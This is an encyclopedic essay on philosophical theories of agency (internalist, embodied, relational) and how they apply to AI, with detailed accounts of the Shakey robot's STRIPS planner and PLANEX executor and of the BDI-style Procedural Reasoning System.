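# Internalist, embodied and relational theories of agency and how each applies to AI systems

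## Agency and three accounts of what it consists in

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely being moved by something else or producing an output. Adult humans have it, many philosophers now credit animals with it, and computer scientists have called some of their programs agents for decades. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether those programs really act, and much of this disagreement stems from an older one about what agency consists in. Internalists locate agency in the agent's goals, beliefs and plans. Embodied theorists locate it in how a body interacts with its surroundings from moment to moment. Relational theorists locate it in the interactions among people, machines and institutions that make a movement or a printed sentence someone's action.

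### Doing something and having something happen

A woman raises her hand to greet a friend. Later, in a laboratory, a magnetic pulse to her brain makes the same hand go up. A bystander might see no difference, but only the greeting was something she did rather than something that happened to her. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) draws a similar distinction between outputs an artificial system produces through a process of learning and outputs caused by a glitch in a circuit.

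Wong cautions that sorting a machine's outputs into learned ones and glitches does not yet show that the learned ones are actions. Which of a system's doings are exercises of agency is a separate question from whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the first question because their standard example was a healthy adult human, whose status as an agent nobody questioned. With a machine, that status has to be established first.

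The best-known answer to what agency consists in for humans comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers from 1963 onward appear in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson describes three ways a man might spill his coffee. In the first, he means to spill it. In the second, he empties his cup on purpose, thinking that the coffee in it is tea. In the third, someone jiggles his hand. He can truly say "I spilled the coffee" in all three cases, but in the third the spilling is not his action. In the second, he acts even though he doesn't mean to spill coffee, because he intentionally empties the cup, and emptying the cup is the same event as spilling the coffee. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if what he did is intentional under some description.

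The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe had already worked out the idea of a description under which an action is intentional. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagines a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the supply of a house and poisoning the people who live there, all with the same movements. To find the descriptions that are intentional, one asks "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* runs through the questions: why move your arm, because I'm pumping; why pump, because I'm replenishing the water supply. Suppose that the handle also squeaks and the man hasn't noticed. He has no reason to offer for the squeaking. It is still something he does, since it is the same event as the pumping. (Some philosophers prefer to count it as a second action, which the pumping generates.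 It still depends on something he does intentionally.)

On the standard conception, an action is behaviour that is intentional under some description. This leaves open what makes behaviour intentional, which the standard theory explains in terms of causes. In his 1963 paper, Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge, and believes that this action is of that kind. Together, the attitude and the belief cause the action. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks exercise would achieve that, and exercises. He could still be exercising for some other reason entirely. Davidson argued that the causal role of the man's desire and belief makes it true that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight.

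Later philosophers added intentions as mental states distinct from desires and beliefs. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal theory possibly the most widespread theory of intentional action. Davidson himself pointed out a well-known problem with it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and forms the intention of loosening his hold. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. The right mental states have caused the right movement, but he has not performed an action. The states must therefore cause the movement "in the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes such deviant causal chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. They are also a problem for anyone studying machines, since a goal-like state that helps cause an output would not by itself make the output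 an action.

One can accept the conception that all action is intentional under some description and still doubt the theory that inner causes make it intentional. Davidson listed Anscombe among the writers who had given up the view that reasons are causes. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach "strikingly social" because it begins with a question one person can ask another.

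### What engineers call an agent

Computer science defines agents much more broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the field's leading textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors and switches. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this definition first among seven from the field.

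A thermostat qualifies as an agent under the textbook definition, which requires only that a system sense its environment and act on it. Its sensor measures the room's temperature, and when the reading falls below the set point, a switch closes and turns on the boiler.

On the standard conception, the thermostat's switching would have to be intentional under some description, and it is hard to find one. The thermostat turned on the boiler because the room cooled, but that is a cause rather than a reason, and the wish for a warm room is the householder's reason. On the standard theory, the thermostat would have to want the room warm and believe that it is cold. Most defenders of the theory hold that a system can correctly be said to want or believe something only if it has internal states with the right content, and a sensor reading that rises and falls with the temperature is a poor candidate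 for a belief.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that whether to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system depends on whether doing so helps predict its behavior. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts that test for a minimal kind of goal. Dung says a pocket calculator fails because there is no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains. A thermostat doesn't obviously fail, since it maintains a temperature and restores it after somebody opens a window. But anyone who knows the wiring can predict this without mentioning goals, so the case is debatable.

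Some engineering definitions are stricter. One from 1997 requires a system to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", and one from 2023 requires it to work towards goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance, which excludes the thermostat. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig start from the "undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents, and finds it odd that AI researchers are much more careful about claiming that their machines have intelligence or understanding. The complaint is fair, but a definition meant to identify what engineers build needs little defence until someone uses it to draw conclusions about intention or blame.

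### The three accounts

On an internalist theory, agency depends on states and processes inside a bounded system, such as goals, beliefs and plans. The best-known example is the standard theory, on which a being can act if its inner states are organised so that the right desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements. Some authors call internalist views capacity-based. Internalists disagree about which inner states matter, with candidates including beliefs and desires, plans, and higher-order attitudes towards one's own desires. Wong's broader term "architectural" covers these views as well as Anscombe and the physiology of the nervous system. To assess a machine, an internalist asks whether some part of its program or network represents an outcome, and whether that representation helps to select what the machine does next. Good behaviour is only indirect evidence of this,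 because two systems could behave alike and work quite differently.

Embodied theorists hold instead that agency depends on a body continuously sensing and acting in its environment, where what it senses shapes how it moves and each movement changes what it senses next. Their favourite human examples are driving a car and improvising jazz. They argue that such skills would need implausibly many specific inner representations if every adjustment had to go through one, and that direct guidance by the situation explains them more simply. Defenders of the standard theory reply that the driver is usually on the way somewhere, so a full explanation has to mention a long-term goal. Some embodied theorists accept this and others don't. Those who hold the enactive account make a further claim, tying agency to a system's activity of maintaining itself. When embodied theorists consider a machine, they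 ask how it is coupled to its surroundings.

A relational theory locates agency in relations among people, technologies and institutions. Suppose a program prints the word "approved". On a test bench, this is a string of characters. In a bank that has connected the program to its lending system, under contracts a court would enforce, the same string grants a loan. Everyone accepts that relations matter as causes, since people learn to act from other people and machines need builders. The relational claim is stronger. In the philosopher Andrea Westlund's work on personal autonomy, an account is genuinely relational only if the relations are part of what the thing is, as well as helping to bring it about. A relational theorist asks what arrangement makes a machine's output count as an action, and may also ask whose action it is.

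Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, proposes merging a planning theory, the enactive account and a sociological relational theory into one model for simulating societies that contain AI tools. This may work for simulation, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular machine acts. A machine could have plans or a body well coupled to its environment without having both, and a merged theory would still need a criterion for which of those matters.

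### Autonomy, responsibility, consciousness

Autonomy is one of three other notions that people often bring in when they talk about agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, for AI systems, as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control, and grade it on a scale adapted from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Philosophers often use the word for something more demanding, closer to governing oneself by one's own ends. Agency differs from autonomy in both senses. A clerk who follows instructions to the letter still acts, despite lacking autonomy in that work. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It can move and knock things over without help, but it isn't an agent because it pursues no goal.

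Moral responsibility is more closely tied to agency, but something can act without being morally responsible. Davidson observed that to attribute agency is typically to accuse someone or to assign responsibility. Yet a cat that pushes a glass off a table has done something, and we don't consider it guilty. Dung treats moral agency, which is acting on moral reasons, as a special form of agency and not a requirement for agency in general. Someone can also be responsible for harm that something else produced, as when an owner pays for the damage a machine did.

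Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, for two reasons. Consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, so a definition that depended on it would make every claim about agency equally hard to check. A notion of agency that is separate from consciousness can also help explain things, for instance when comparing kinds of animals or machines. This approach leaves open whether the more demanding forms of agency require consciousness.

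### Language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Most language models are then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks, but their output is still text. That is why Dung says that language models without additions lack both autonomy and efficacy, where efficacy means affecting the world without an intermediary. In Dung's example, ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, and a person has to act on whatever it produces.

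A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, stored notes and a task. An ordinary program gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the model's output includes a command, the program carries it out, adds the result and any saved notes to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops the loop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly describe a powerful general model with additions for reasoning, memory and tool use. An early example in their paper is a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, which a program could use to read screenshots, move a cursor and click.

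The loop can supply much of the missing autonomy and efficacy without changing the network's weights. This is awkward for internalists, who have to say whether the bounded system is the network alone or the network together with its notes and the program that runs it. People still supply most of these agents' goals. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, that the freedom of current systems lies mainly in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

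### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

On 22 May 2026 IVADO, a research consortium in Montreal, held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". According to the conference report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), they don't. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, of McGill University, said that philosophers expect an agent to pursue its own ends, whereas computer scientists apply the word to systems that use tools to perform tasks toward goals that someone else assigns. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, attributed many of the disagreements to poor translation and asked researchers to state what they mean by "agency" and how they measure it.

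The philosophers disagreed among themselves, so translation can't be the whole problem. For the ethicist Dominic Martin, an agent needs only to represent parts of the world, have something like goals or preferences, and be able to act in light of both. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense. Xabier Barandiaran, a leading proponent of the enactive account, called contemporary AI a form of intelligence without agency. Clémence Bergerot, whose own research uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), was more guarded than Martin. She granted such systems only rudimentary and limited versions of agency, because their designers fix both the goals and the boundary between agent and environment.

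Several speakers did not want to treat agency as a yes-or-no question. Jeff Sebo distinguished three kinds of agency. Minimal agency is goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to revise these in light of reasons. He advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, rather than whether a system is "really" an agent.

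Dung develops this idea in more detail, by scoring a system separately on five dimensions.

| Dimension in Dung's account | What raises the score | Minimal examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out or maintaining certain states; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | All living things; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | All animals; a game-playing program that learns from reward |
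| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Having learned to value steps for what they make possible later | Scrub jays; systems that learn from reward |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs; reflecting on one's reasons and revising them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

Dung argues that all-or-nothing accounts of agency are too uninformative. If only humans are agents, or if nearly every animal and AI system is one, then the word "agent" can't describe how a chess engine differs from a cat. A profile of agency can describe that difference without requiring a judgment about which system has more agency overall. The only threshold in Dung's account is that a system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent.

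Chai and Railton give a similar account based on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva has them to a low degree. It has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light and finds a spot on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and starts itself up to check for dust also has them to a low degree. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either the larva or the vacuum cleaner an agent, provided that people keep its limits in mind. They contrast both with a grain of sand that the current tosses about.

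Graded profiles are clearly better than a yes-or-no verdict for comparing actual systems, but they do not settle which capacities belong on the list, and the lists are not neutral between theories. Dung assumes that agency could exist in silicon as well as in flesh, partly because an account that ruled out artificial agents could not describe the differences between them. At least five of Chai and Railton's seven capacities are ones an internalist would look for anyway. An enactive theorist would start from a different list. In a 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues required even the simplest agent to keep itself in existence through its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this requirement, but the vacuum cleaner is not even a minimal agent on their account, however well it has learned the room.

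## Shakey: a robot that acts on a plan it has computed

Shakey was a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It suits the internalist account unusually well because its programmers stored a description of the world, a goal and a plan as separate items in a computer's memory. Researchers can therefore examine the memory to see whether a represented outcome helps to select the robot's movements, instead of guessing from its behavior.

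### The robot and its rooms

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints parts of the project's technical reports, mostly on the more capable of the robot's two versions, which the team completed in 1971. A separate motor drove the wheel on each side of the vehicle. A television camera and a range-finder sat in a head that could turn and tilt. Touch sensors called cat-whiskers stuck out around the edge, and a bar at the front pushed boxes. The vehicle carried no computer that could plan. It exchanged commands and pictures by radio with two stationary computers, so the bounded system an internalist examines has to include them.

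Shakey's surroundings were real but heavily simplified. The 1971 experiments used seven rooms, counting a hallway, and a few large boxes. The team painted its boxes and wedges an even red, grey or white so that the sensors could pick them out. Rodney Brooks, who built robots without central plans, later complained that researchers who worked like this did the abstraction for the machine. The team also chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect, but was surprised when steep camera angles brought out the tiles' texture and set off false alarms. According to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, the robot could make a plan and carry it out over a period of hours on a very good day.

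The computer kept a world model, a list of formulas in predicate calculus, which is a standard logical notation. For example, INROOM(BOX1, R2) means that the box BOX1 is in room R2. For the 1971 experiments, the model began with 170 formulas. They gave the positions of walls, doors and boxes, which doorways were clear, and an estimate of the error in the robot's recorded position. This estimate grew with every movement. When it passed a set tolerance, a program photographed a nearby corner or doorjamb and used the picture to correct the position.

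Nilsson divides the system into five levels. The lowest is the vehicle and its radio link. The second consists of simple commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of routines for larger actions, such as pushing a box or going through a doorway. The fourth is a planning program called STRIPS, which arranges these routines into a plan, and the fifth is PLANEX, which runs the plan.

### How STRIPS finds a plan

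In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described the planner as a program that searches for a sequence of operators to turn an initial world model into one in which it can prove a given goal formula. An operator is the planner's description of an action. In an earlier technical note, also titled *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) distinguished operators from the routines that move the robot. Running a routine turns the robot's wheels, whereas applying an operator only computes the world model that would result, so the planner can work through a series of hypothetical worlds while the robot stands still.

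Each operator has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The precondition is a formula that must follow from the current model before the operator can be applied. The delete list contains the formulas that will no longer hold after the action, and the add list contains those that will begin to hold. All other formulas in the model stay the same.

STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its operator's lists mention, which saved a great deal of work. In an earlier planner by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write special axioms for whatever an action left unchanged. After each robot movement in a plan, the program might have to prove that a box on the far side of the room was still where it had been. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the frame problem.

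STRIPS chooses operators using a strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. It first tries to prove the goal from the current model. If it can't complete the proof, it treats the unproved part as the difference between the present state and the goal, and looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. The precondition of that operator becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats until some operator's precondition already holds. Often several operators could help, so STRIPS builds and searches a tree of alternatives.

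### Fetching a box from the next room

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example. The robot is in room R1 and a box is in R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with a third room, R3. The goal is for some box to be in R1, written ∃x [BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1)]. The planner has two operators.

| | GOTHRU(door, from, to) | PUSHTHRU(box, door, from, to) |
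| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | The robot goes through a door into another room | The robot pushes a box through a door into another room |
| Precondition | INROOM(ROBOT, from) ∧ CONNECTS(door, from, to) | INROOM(box, from) ∧ INROOM(ROBOT, from) ∧ CONNECTS(door, from, to) |
| Delete list | INROOM(ROBOT, any room) | INROOM(ROBOT, any room); INROOM(box, any room) |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, to) | INROOM(ROBOT, to); INROOM(box, to) |

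The search runs backwards from the goal until it reaches something the robot can do at once.

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the initial model and fails, because the only box is in R2. The proof could continue if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1). PUSHTHRU can add that formula, with BOX1 as the box and R1 as the destination.
2. The precondition of this push becomes a subgoal. The box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must lead from there to R1. If that room is R2 and the door is D1, the only missing formula is INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
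3. GOTHRU can add INROOM(ROBOT, R2). Its own precondition is that the robot be in a room with a door to R2, which follows from the initial model, since the robot is in R1 and D1 connects the two rooms.
4. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to the model. The precondition of the push now holds, so it applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) and then succeeds in proving the goal.

The model passes through three states.

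| | Initial state | After GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | After PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) |
| Box | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |
| Unchanged | BOX(BOX1); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2); CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3) | The same | The same |

The general rule that a door connecting one room to another also connects the second to the first stays in the model throughout. STRIPS needs this rule to prove that the robot can come back through D1.

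The plan is therefore GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). So far, the robot has not moved.

### How PLANEX carries it out

A robot's wheels can slip, and its model of the world can be wrong. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX handles such errors. For each point in the plan, the program computes a "kernel", the set of formulas that must be true at that point for the remaining steps to work. It works backward from the last kernel, which contains the formulas STRIPS used to prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the next action's preconditions, plus anything in the following kernel that the action won't supply.

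For the box plan, the last kernel requires BOX1 to be a box and to be in R1. The kernel before the push requires the robot and the box both to be in R2, along with the facts about the door. The kernel before the first step requires the robot to be in R1 and the box in R2. Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels against the current model, starting with the last. If the last kernel is true, PLANEX stops. Otherwise, it carries out the step that belongs to the first kernel it finds true. If the box slides off the bar while still in R2, the kernel before the push is true again and the robot pushes again. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS, which looks for a short plan that would make one of them true.

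Fikes describes an imagined run in which the robot has to bring three boxes together and its model is wrong in several ways. The robot drives towards the first box's location in the model, bumps into a box that isn't in the model, backs off and takes a picture. It goes around the box, reaches the location and touches nothing. Another picture shows that the first box is actually right beside the second, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. On the way to fetch the third box, the robot finds that a door listed as open in the model is closed. No kernel is true now, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

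STRIPS also stored its plans in a general form, with blanks in place of particular rooms and doors. The researchers planned a test that used these plans with the real robot, and Nilsson says they later carried it out and filmed it. The task was to block a certain doorway with a box, and the plan took the robot through a middle room. The researchers put an unexpected box in front of the door leading out of that room. In the run as they had planned it, the robot takes a picture and adds the box to its model. PLANEX then looks for another way to fill in the blanks and finds a route through a different room that fits the same stored plan, so no new planning is needed.

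### Belief, desire and intention

In *Shakey*, a history of the project, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) ask how a physical object can have a mind. An internalist about agency can start with the more modest question of whether Shakey had states that functioned as beliefs, desires and intentions. The obvious candidates are the world model for the belief, the goal formula for the desire, and the stored plan for the intention.

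The model, the goal and the plan each affect what the robot does. In Fikes's imagined run, the robot goes to where its model places the box, although the box is elsewhere, just as people act on false beliefs. If the goal were instead to have a box in R3, the same model would lead to a different plan, and the robot would push the box through D2. When two routes lead to the goal, the robot follows the one that STRIPS has stored. PLANEX also keeps to a plan as long as there is still some way to complete it, which is a basic form of commitment that later programmers made much more explicit.

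The model also differs from a thermostat's temperature reading, which only opens or closes a switch. How the robot responds to the formula INROOM(BOX1, R2) depends on its goal. It may enter R2 if the goal is to fetch the box, but it has nothing to do if the goal is to have a box in R2.

The plan even has the structure that Anscombe looked for with the question "Why?". Fikes and colleagues stored plans in a triangular table that shows which later step needs each effect of an earlier one, and separates these effects from mere side effects. Why does the robot go through D1? Because the push requires it to be in R2. Why does it push? Because the goal requires the box to be in R1. The push also leaves the robot itself in R1, but nothing in the plan needs this, so PLANEX doesn't check for it. It is like the squeaking of the pump handle, something the robot does that has no place in its reasons.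 (A language model can print a list of steps too, but how well it plans, and whether anything inside it works like this table, are harder to establish.)

The desire is the weakest of the three matches. A researcher typed each task in English, and another program translated it into a formula. Shakey never had to weigh one goal against another or against the effort of pursuing it. Davidson's "pro attitudes" include a sense of duty, so an internalist could count the formula as something like an order the robot had accepted. That seems to me a reasonable stretch of the theory's terms, though "accepted" is a generous description because Shakey had no way to refuse.

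### Getting there by accident

The accident in a deviant causal chain can come between the intention and the movement, as it does for the climber who lost his grip through nerves, or between the movement and the result, as in another of Davidson's cases. A man shoots at someone and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

PLANEX checks each stage of the plan, but that doesn't rule such cases out. Suppose that Shakey, rolling towards BOX1, hits another box, which knocks BOX1 through the doorway into R1. Once Shakey has corrected its model from a picture, the last kernel is true and PLANEX reports success, because it checks whether the formulas are true and not how they came to be true. Engineers benefit from this, since, as Nilsson points out, PLANEX can skip ahead when "a stroke of luck" has made some steps unnecessary. But on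 the causal theory, passing the check doesn't show that the robot fetched the box intentionally.

A stricter executor could require each effect to appear while the operator that should produce it is running, since the triangular table already lists every effect under its operator. This requirement would exclude the collision on the way to the box, but not a collision during the push itself, if the box slipped off the bar and something else knocked it through the door.

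Shakey's lower levels do better here. While the robot pushes a box, a routine repeatedly checks whether the box is close enough to its target, has gone past it or has hit a wall, and whether the robot is still touching the box. If the bar loses contact, a reflex stops the wheels. So in an ordinary push, the movement depends on where the box is and where the plan requires it to go.

In a machine version of the climber case, a long bout of planning overheats a circuit, and the fault sends a false signal that happens to roll the robot through D1, as the plan requires. The planning caused the movement, but the robot would have rolled through D1 even if the plan had named D2. In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a test along these lines, under which what the agent does must vary with the content of the intention. The ordinary push passes this test, but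 the overheated robot's movement does not.

Peacocke also saw a difficulty, which would arise for Shakey if a technician read its plan from a printout and steered the vehicle by hand, following every step. The movements would still vary with the content of the plan, but the technician would be driving. The theory therefore has to add that the route from plan to wheels must not pass through another agent's decisions. Shakey's normal route, through a radio link and a few fixed routines, meets that condition. So monitoring by PLANEX is not enough to exclude deviant chains, and control during the movement does more to exclude them. How much control is enough remains an open question for robots, as it does for people.

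### Whose symbols are they?

All of this assumes that INROOM(BOX1, R2) is about a box. The American philosopher John Searle denied that the symbols in a computer are about anything for the computer. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer is in the same position, and that whatever meaning its symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and interpret its output.

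Shakey's documentation contains an example he could use. When Nilsson and Fikes introduce the formula for pushing a box to a place, they remark that the predicates have "the obvious interpretation". That interpretation is obvious to someone who reads English, but the robot would have moved in exactly the same way if the programmers had replaced BOX with a string of random letters throughout the code.

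The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A functionalist will say that replacing the word BOX changes nothing, because the symbol never got its meaning from its spelling. French speakers have beliefs about boxes without using the English word. The symbol BOX1 is about a particular box because pictures of that box change the entries containing BOX1, and those entries steer the robot to that box.

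Searle had anticipated this. He imagined himself inside the robot's head, with some of the symbols coming from a television camera and others driving the motors. He argued that he would still be manipulating symbols without knowing what any of them meant. Jerry Fodor, in a commentary published with the paper, answered that the example shows only that a man sitting in the middle is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things, not that there is no right kind.

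Fodor's answer is better as far as agency goes, because Searle's argument is mainly about understanding, and a state might guide action even if nobody understands it in Searle's sense. But on Fodor's answer, Shakey has fewer beliefs than the labels suggest. The researchers named one room RCLK because it had a clock on the wall, and another RRIL because it was somebody's office. No vision routine looked for clocks, and no action depended on whose office it was, so those meanings belonged only to the designers. The recorded position of a box is different, because the camera could correct it and the pushing routine relied on it. An internalist can therefore say that Shakey had a belief about where an object was and an intention to push it somewhere else, but no belief about a room with a clock.

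## The Procedural Reasoning System: intentions as commitments in software

Shakey could stand still while STRIPS searched for a plan because almost nothing in its rooms moved unless the robot or a researcher moved it. Few agents work in such static surroundings. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that a change has made its assumptions false. It has to reconsider some decisions, or it will keep driving at a door that has closed, but it will get nothing done if it reconsiders every decision after every change. In the 1980s the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people cope with this problem by forming intentions, and researchers at SRI tried to give a robot the same ability.

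### Bratman's planning theory

Davidson's examples mostly concern what someone is doing now. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started instead with intentions about the future and treated them as elements of partial plans. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to attend a meeting across town on Friday afternoon. Until then, her desire to go competed with her other desires. Her decision settles whether she will go, and this changes how she thinks for the rest of the week.

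She no longer weighs the meeting against everything else she could do on Friday. Falling ill might make her reconsider, but a mildly attractive alternative won't. Because she intends to go, she also has to work out how to get across town in time. When a friend suggests a film on Friday afternoon, she turns it down without comparing it with the meeting. On Bratman's theory, then, her intention has three roles, each of which saves her some thinking. It resists reconsideration, poses problems about means, and rules out incompatible options.

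Her plan can stay sketchy for now, because she can't foresee the details of Friday and would waste effort planning them. A sketchy plan also conflicts with fewer other plans. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash on lunch. Her plan conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open, since she could use a credit card.

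Bratman's theory gives internalists something more to look for inside a machine. Davidson holds that a goal-like state matters because it causes a movement. For Bratman, much of an intention's effect comes before any movement, as it shapes what the agent goes on to think about.

### An architecture for an agent short of time

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into an outline for a program. The program keeps a library of recipes, which are known ways of achieving various effects, separate from the plans the agent has adopted. The recipes are a kind of belief, because an agent can know how to replace a screen without intending to.

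One process looks for ways to fill in the adopted plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. Both send their proposals to a compatibility filter, which blocks any option that conflicts with an existing plan. The agent deliberates only about the remaining options, and the result becomes a new intention. To save computation, the filter must use much less of it than deliberation does. For instance, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, although it would then sometimes block compatible options or pass incompatible ones.

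A filter with no exceptions would make the agent dangerously stubborn. The design therefore includes an override, a list of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when an option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. In their example, Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, sets out with a replacement tube to fix a faulty display. They give six versions of this story.

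| What Rosie finds on arrival | What the robot does | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, since this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, since the small gain doesn't cover the time spent |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No |
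| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie does the right thing even though she installs the inferior tube. Nobody could design an override that always gets these cases right. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and adopt the new option. The designer can only choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, a robot that often reconsiders replacing them will waste some time but save some money.

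### Flakey's errand

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was running on a real robot before the 1988 outline appeared. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe using it to control Flakey, a newer SRI robot. They thank Bratman, among other colleagues, for helpful discussions. The philosopher John Pollock calls PRS the first implemented belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture in *Planning Agents*. Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain the three terms as a system's informational, motivational and deliberative states.

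In PRS, the beliefs are a database of logical formulas, much like Shakey's world model, and the desires are a set of current goals. Whereas a STRIPS goal describes the state of the world that a plan should end in, a PRS goal describes a stretch of behaviour, so it can also require that something stay true throughout. Programmers write a library of procedures in advance, each with a condition that makes it relevant and a body that lists subgoals rather than movements. The system puts the procedures it selects on a "process stack", and Georgeff and Lansky count the contents of this stack as the system's intentions.

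They imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. The errand below combines their scenario with the procedures they wrote for navigation.

1. An astronaut asks for a wrench, and the request becomes a goal. The database lists the room where the wrench should be. A program called the interpreter compares goals and beliefs with the conditions in the library and finds that the procedure for going to a room is relevant.
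2. The interpreter puts this procedure on the stack, so the robot now intends to go to that room. If several procedures had been relevant, another procedure, one about the system's own goals and intentions, could have chosen among them.
3. The first subgoal is to plan a route. The result is rough, something like going to the end of the corridor, turning right and finding the third room on the left.
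4. The next subgoal is to leave the present room. A second procedure handles that and updates the robot's recorded position. A third then takes up the route one leg at a time, and procedures for reading the sonar and counting doorways do the detailed work.
5. In the corridor, the robot detects a warning light for one of the station's jets. This adds a belief to the database, and the belief makes a fault-handling procedure relevant, although nothing in the errand called for it.
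6. The system has to rank the two tasks. A procedure written for such conflicts puts the jet first, and the robot begins to diagnose the fault.
7. With the fault dealt with, the robot resumes the errand. It doesn't have to decide all over again whether to fetch the wrench.

The fifth step is the largest difference from Shakey. PLANEX could respond to a closed door because the door mattered to the plan, but it could not abandon the plan to deal with an emergency elsewhere. Georgeff and Lansky complain that earlier systems could replan to reach a fixed goal but couldn't switch to a new one, and that they always finished planning before acting, however urgent the situation.

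The real Flakey did much but not all of this. It planned its route, got out of the room, followed hallways around corners, avoided obstacles and stopped when something blocked its path completely. A person entered the jet fault at a keyboard, and the robot interrupted its task to work through a diagnosis based on actual space shuttle procedures. It operated in benign surroundings with a complete and accurate map. Georgeff and Lansky give no success rates, so the test shows that a robot could run on such a design, but not how reliably.

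### When to let go

A designer still has to decide when the system should give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies. Under blind commitment, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. Under single-minded commitment, it also gives up the intention if it comes to believe success is impossible. Under open-minded commitment, it can give up the intention for either of those reasons or because it no longer has the goal.

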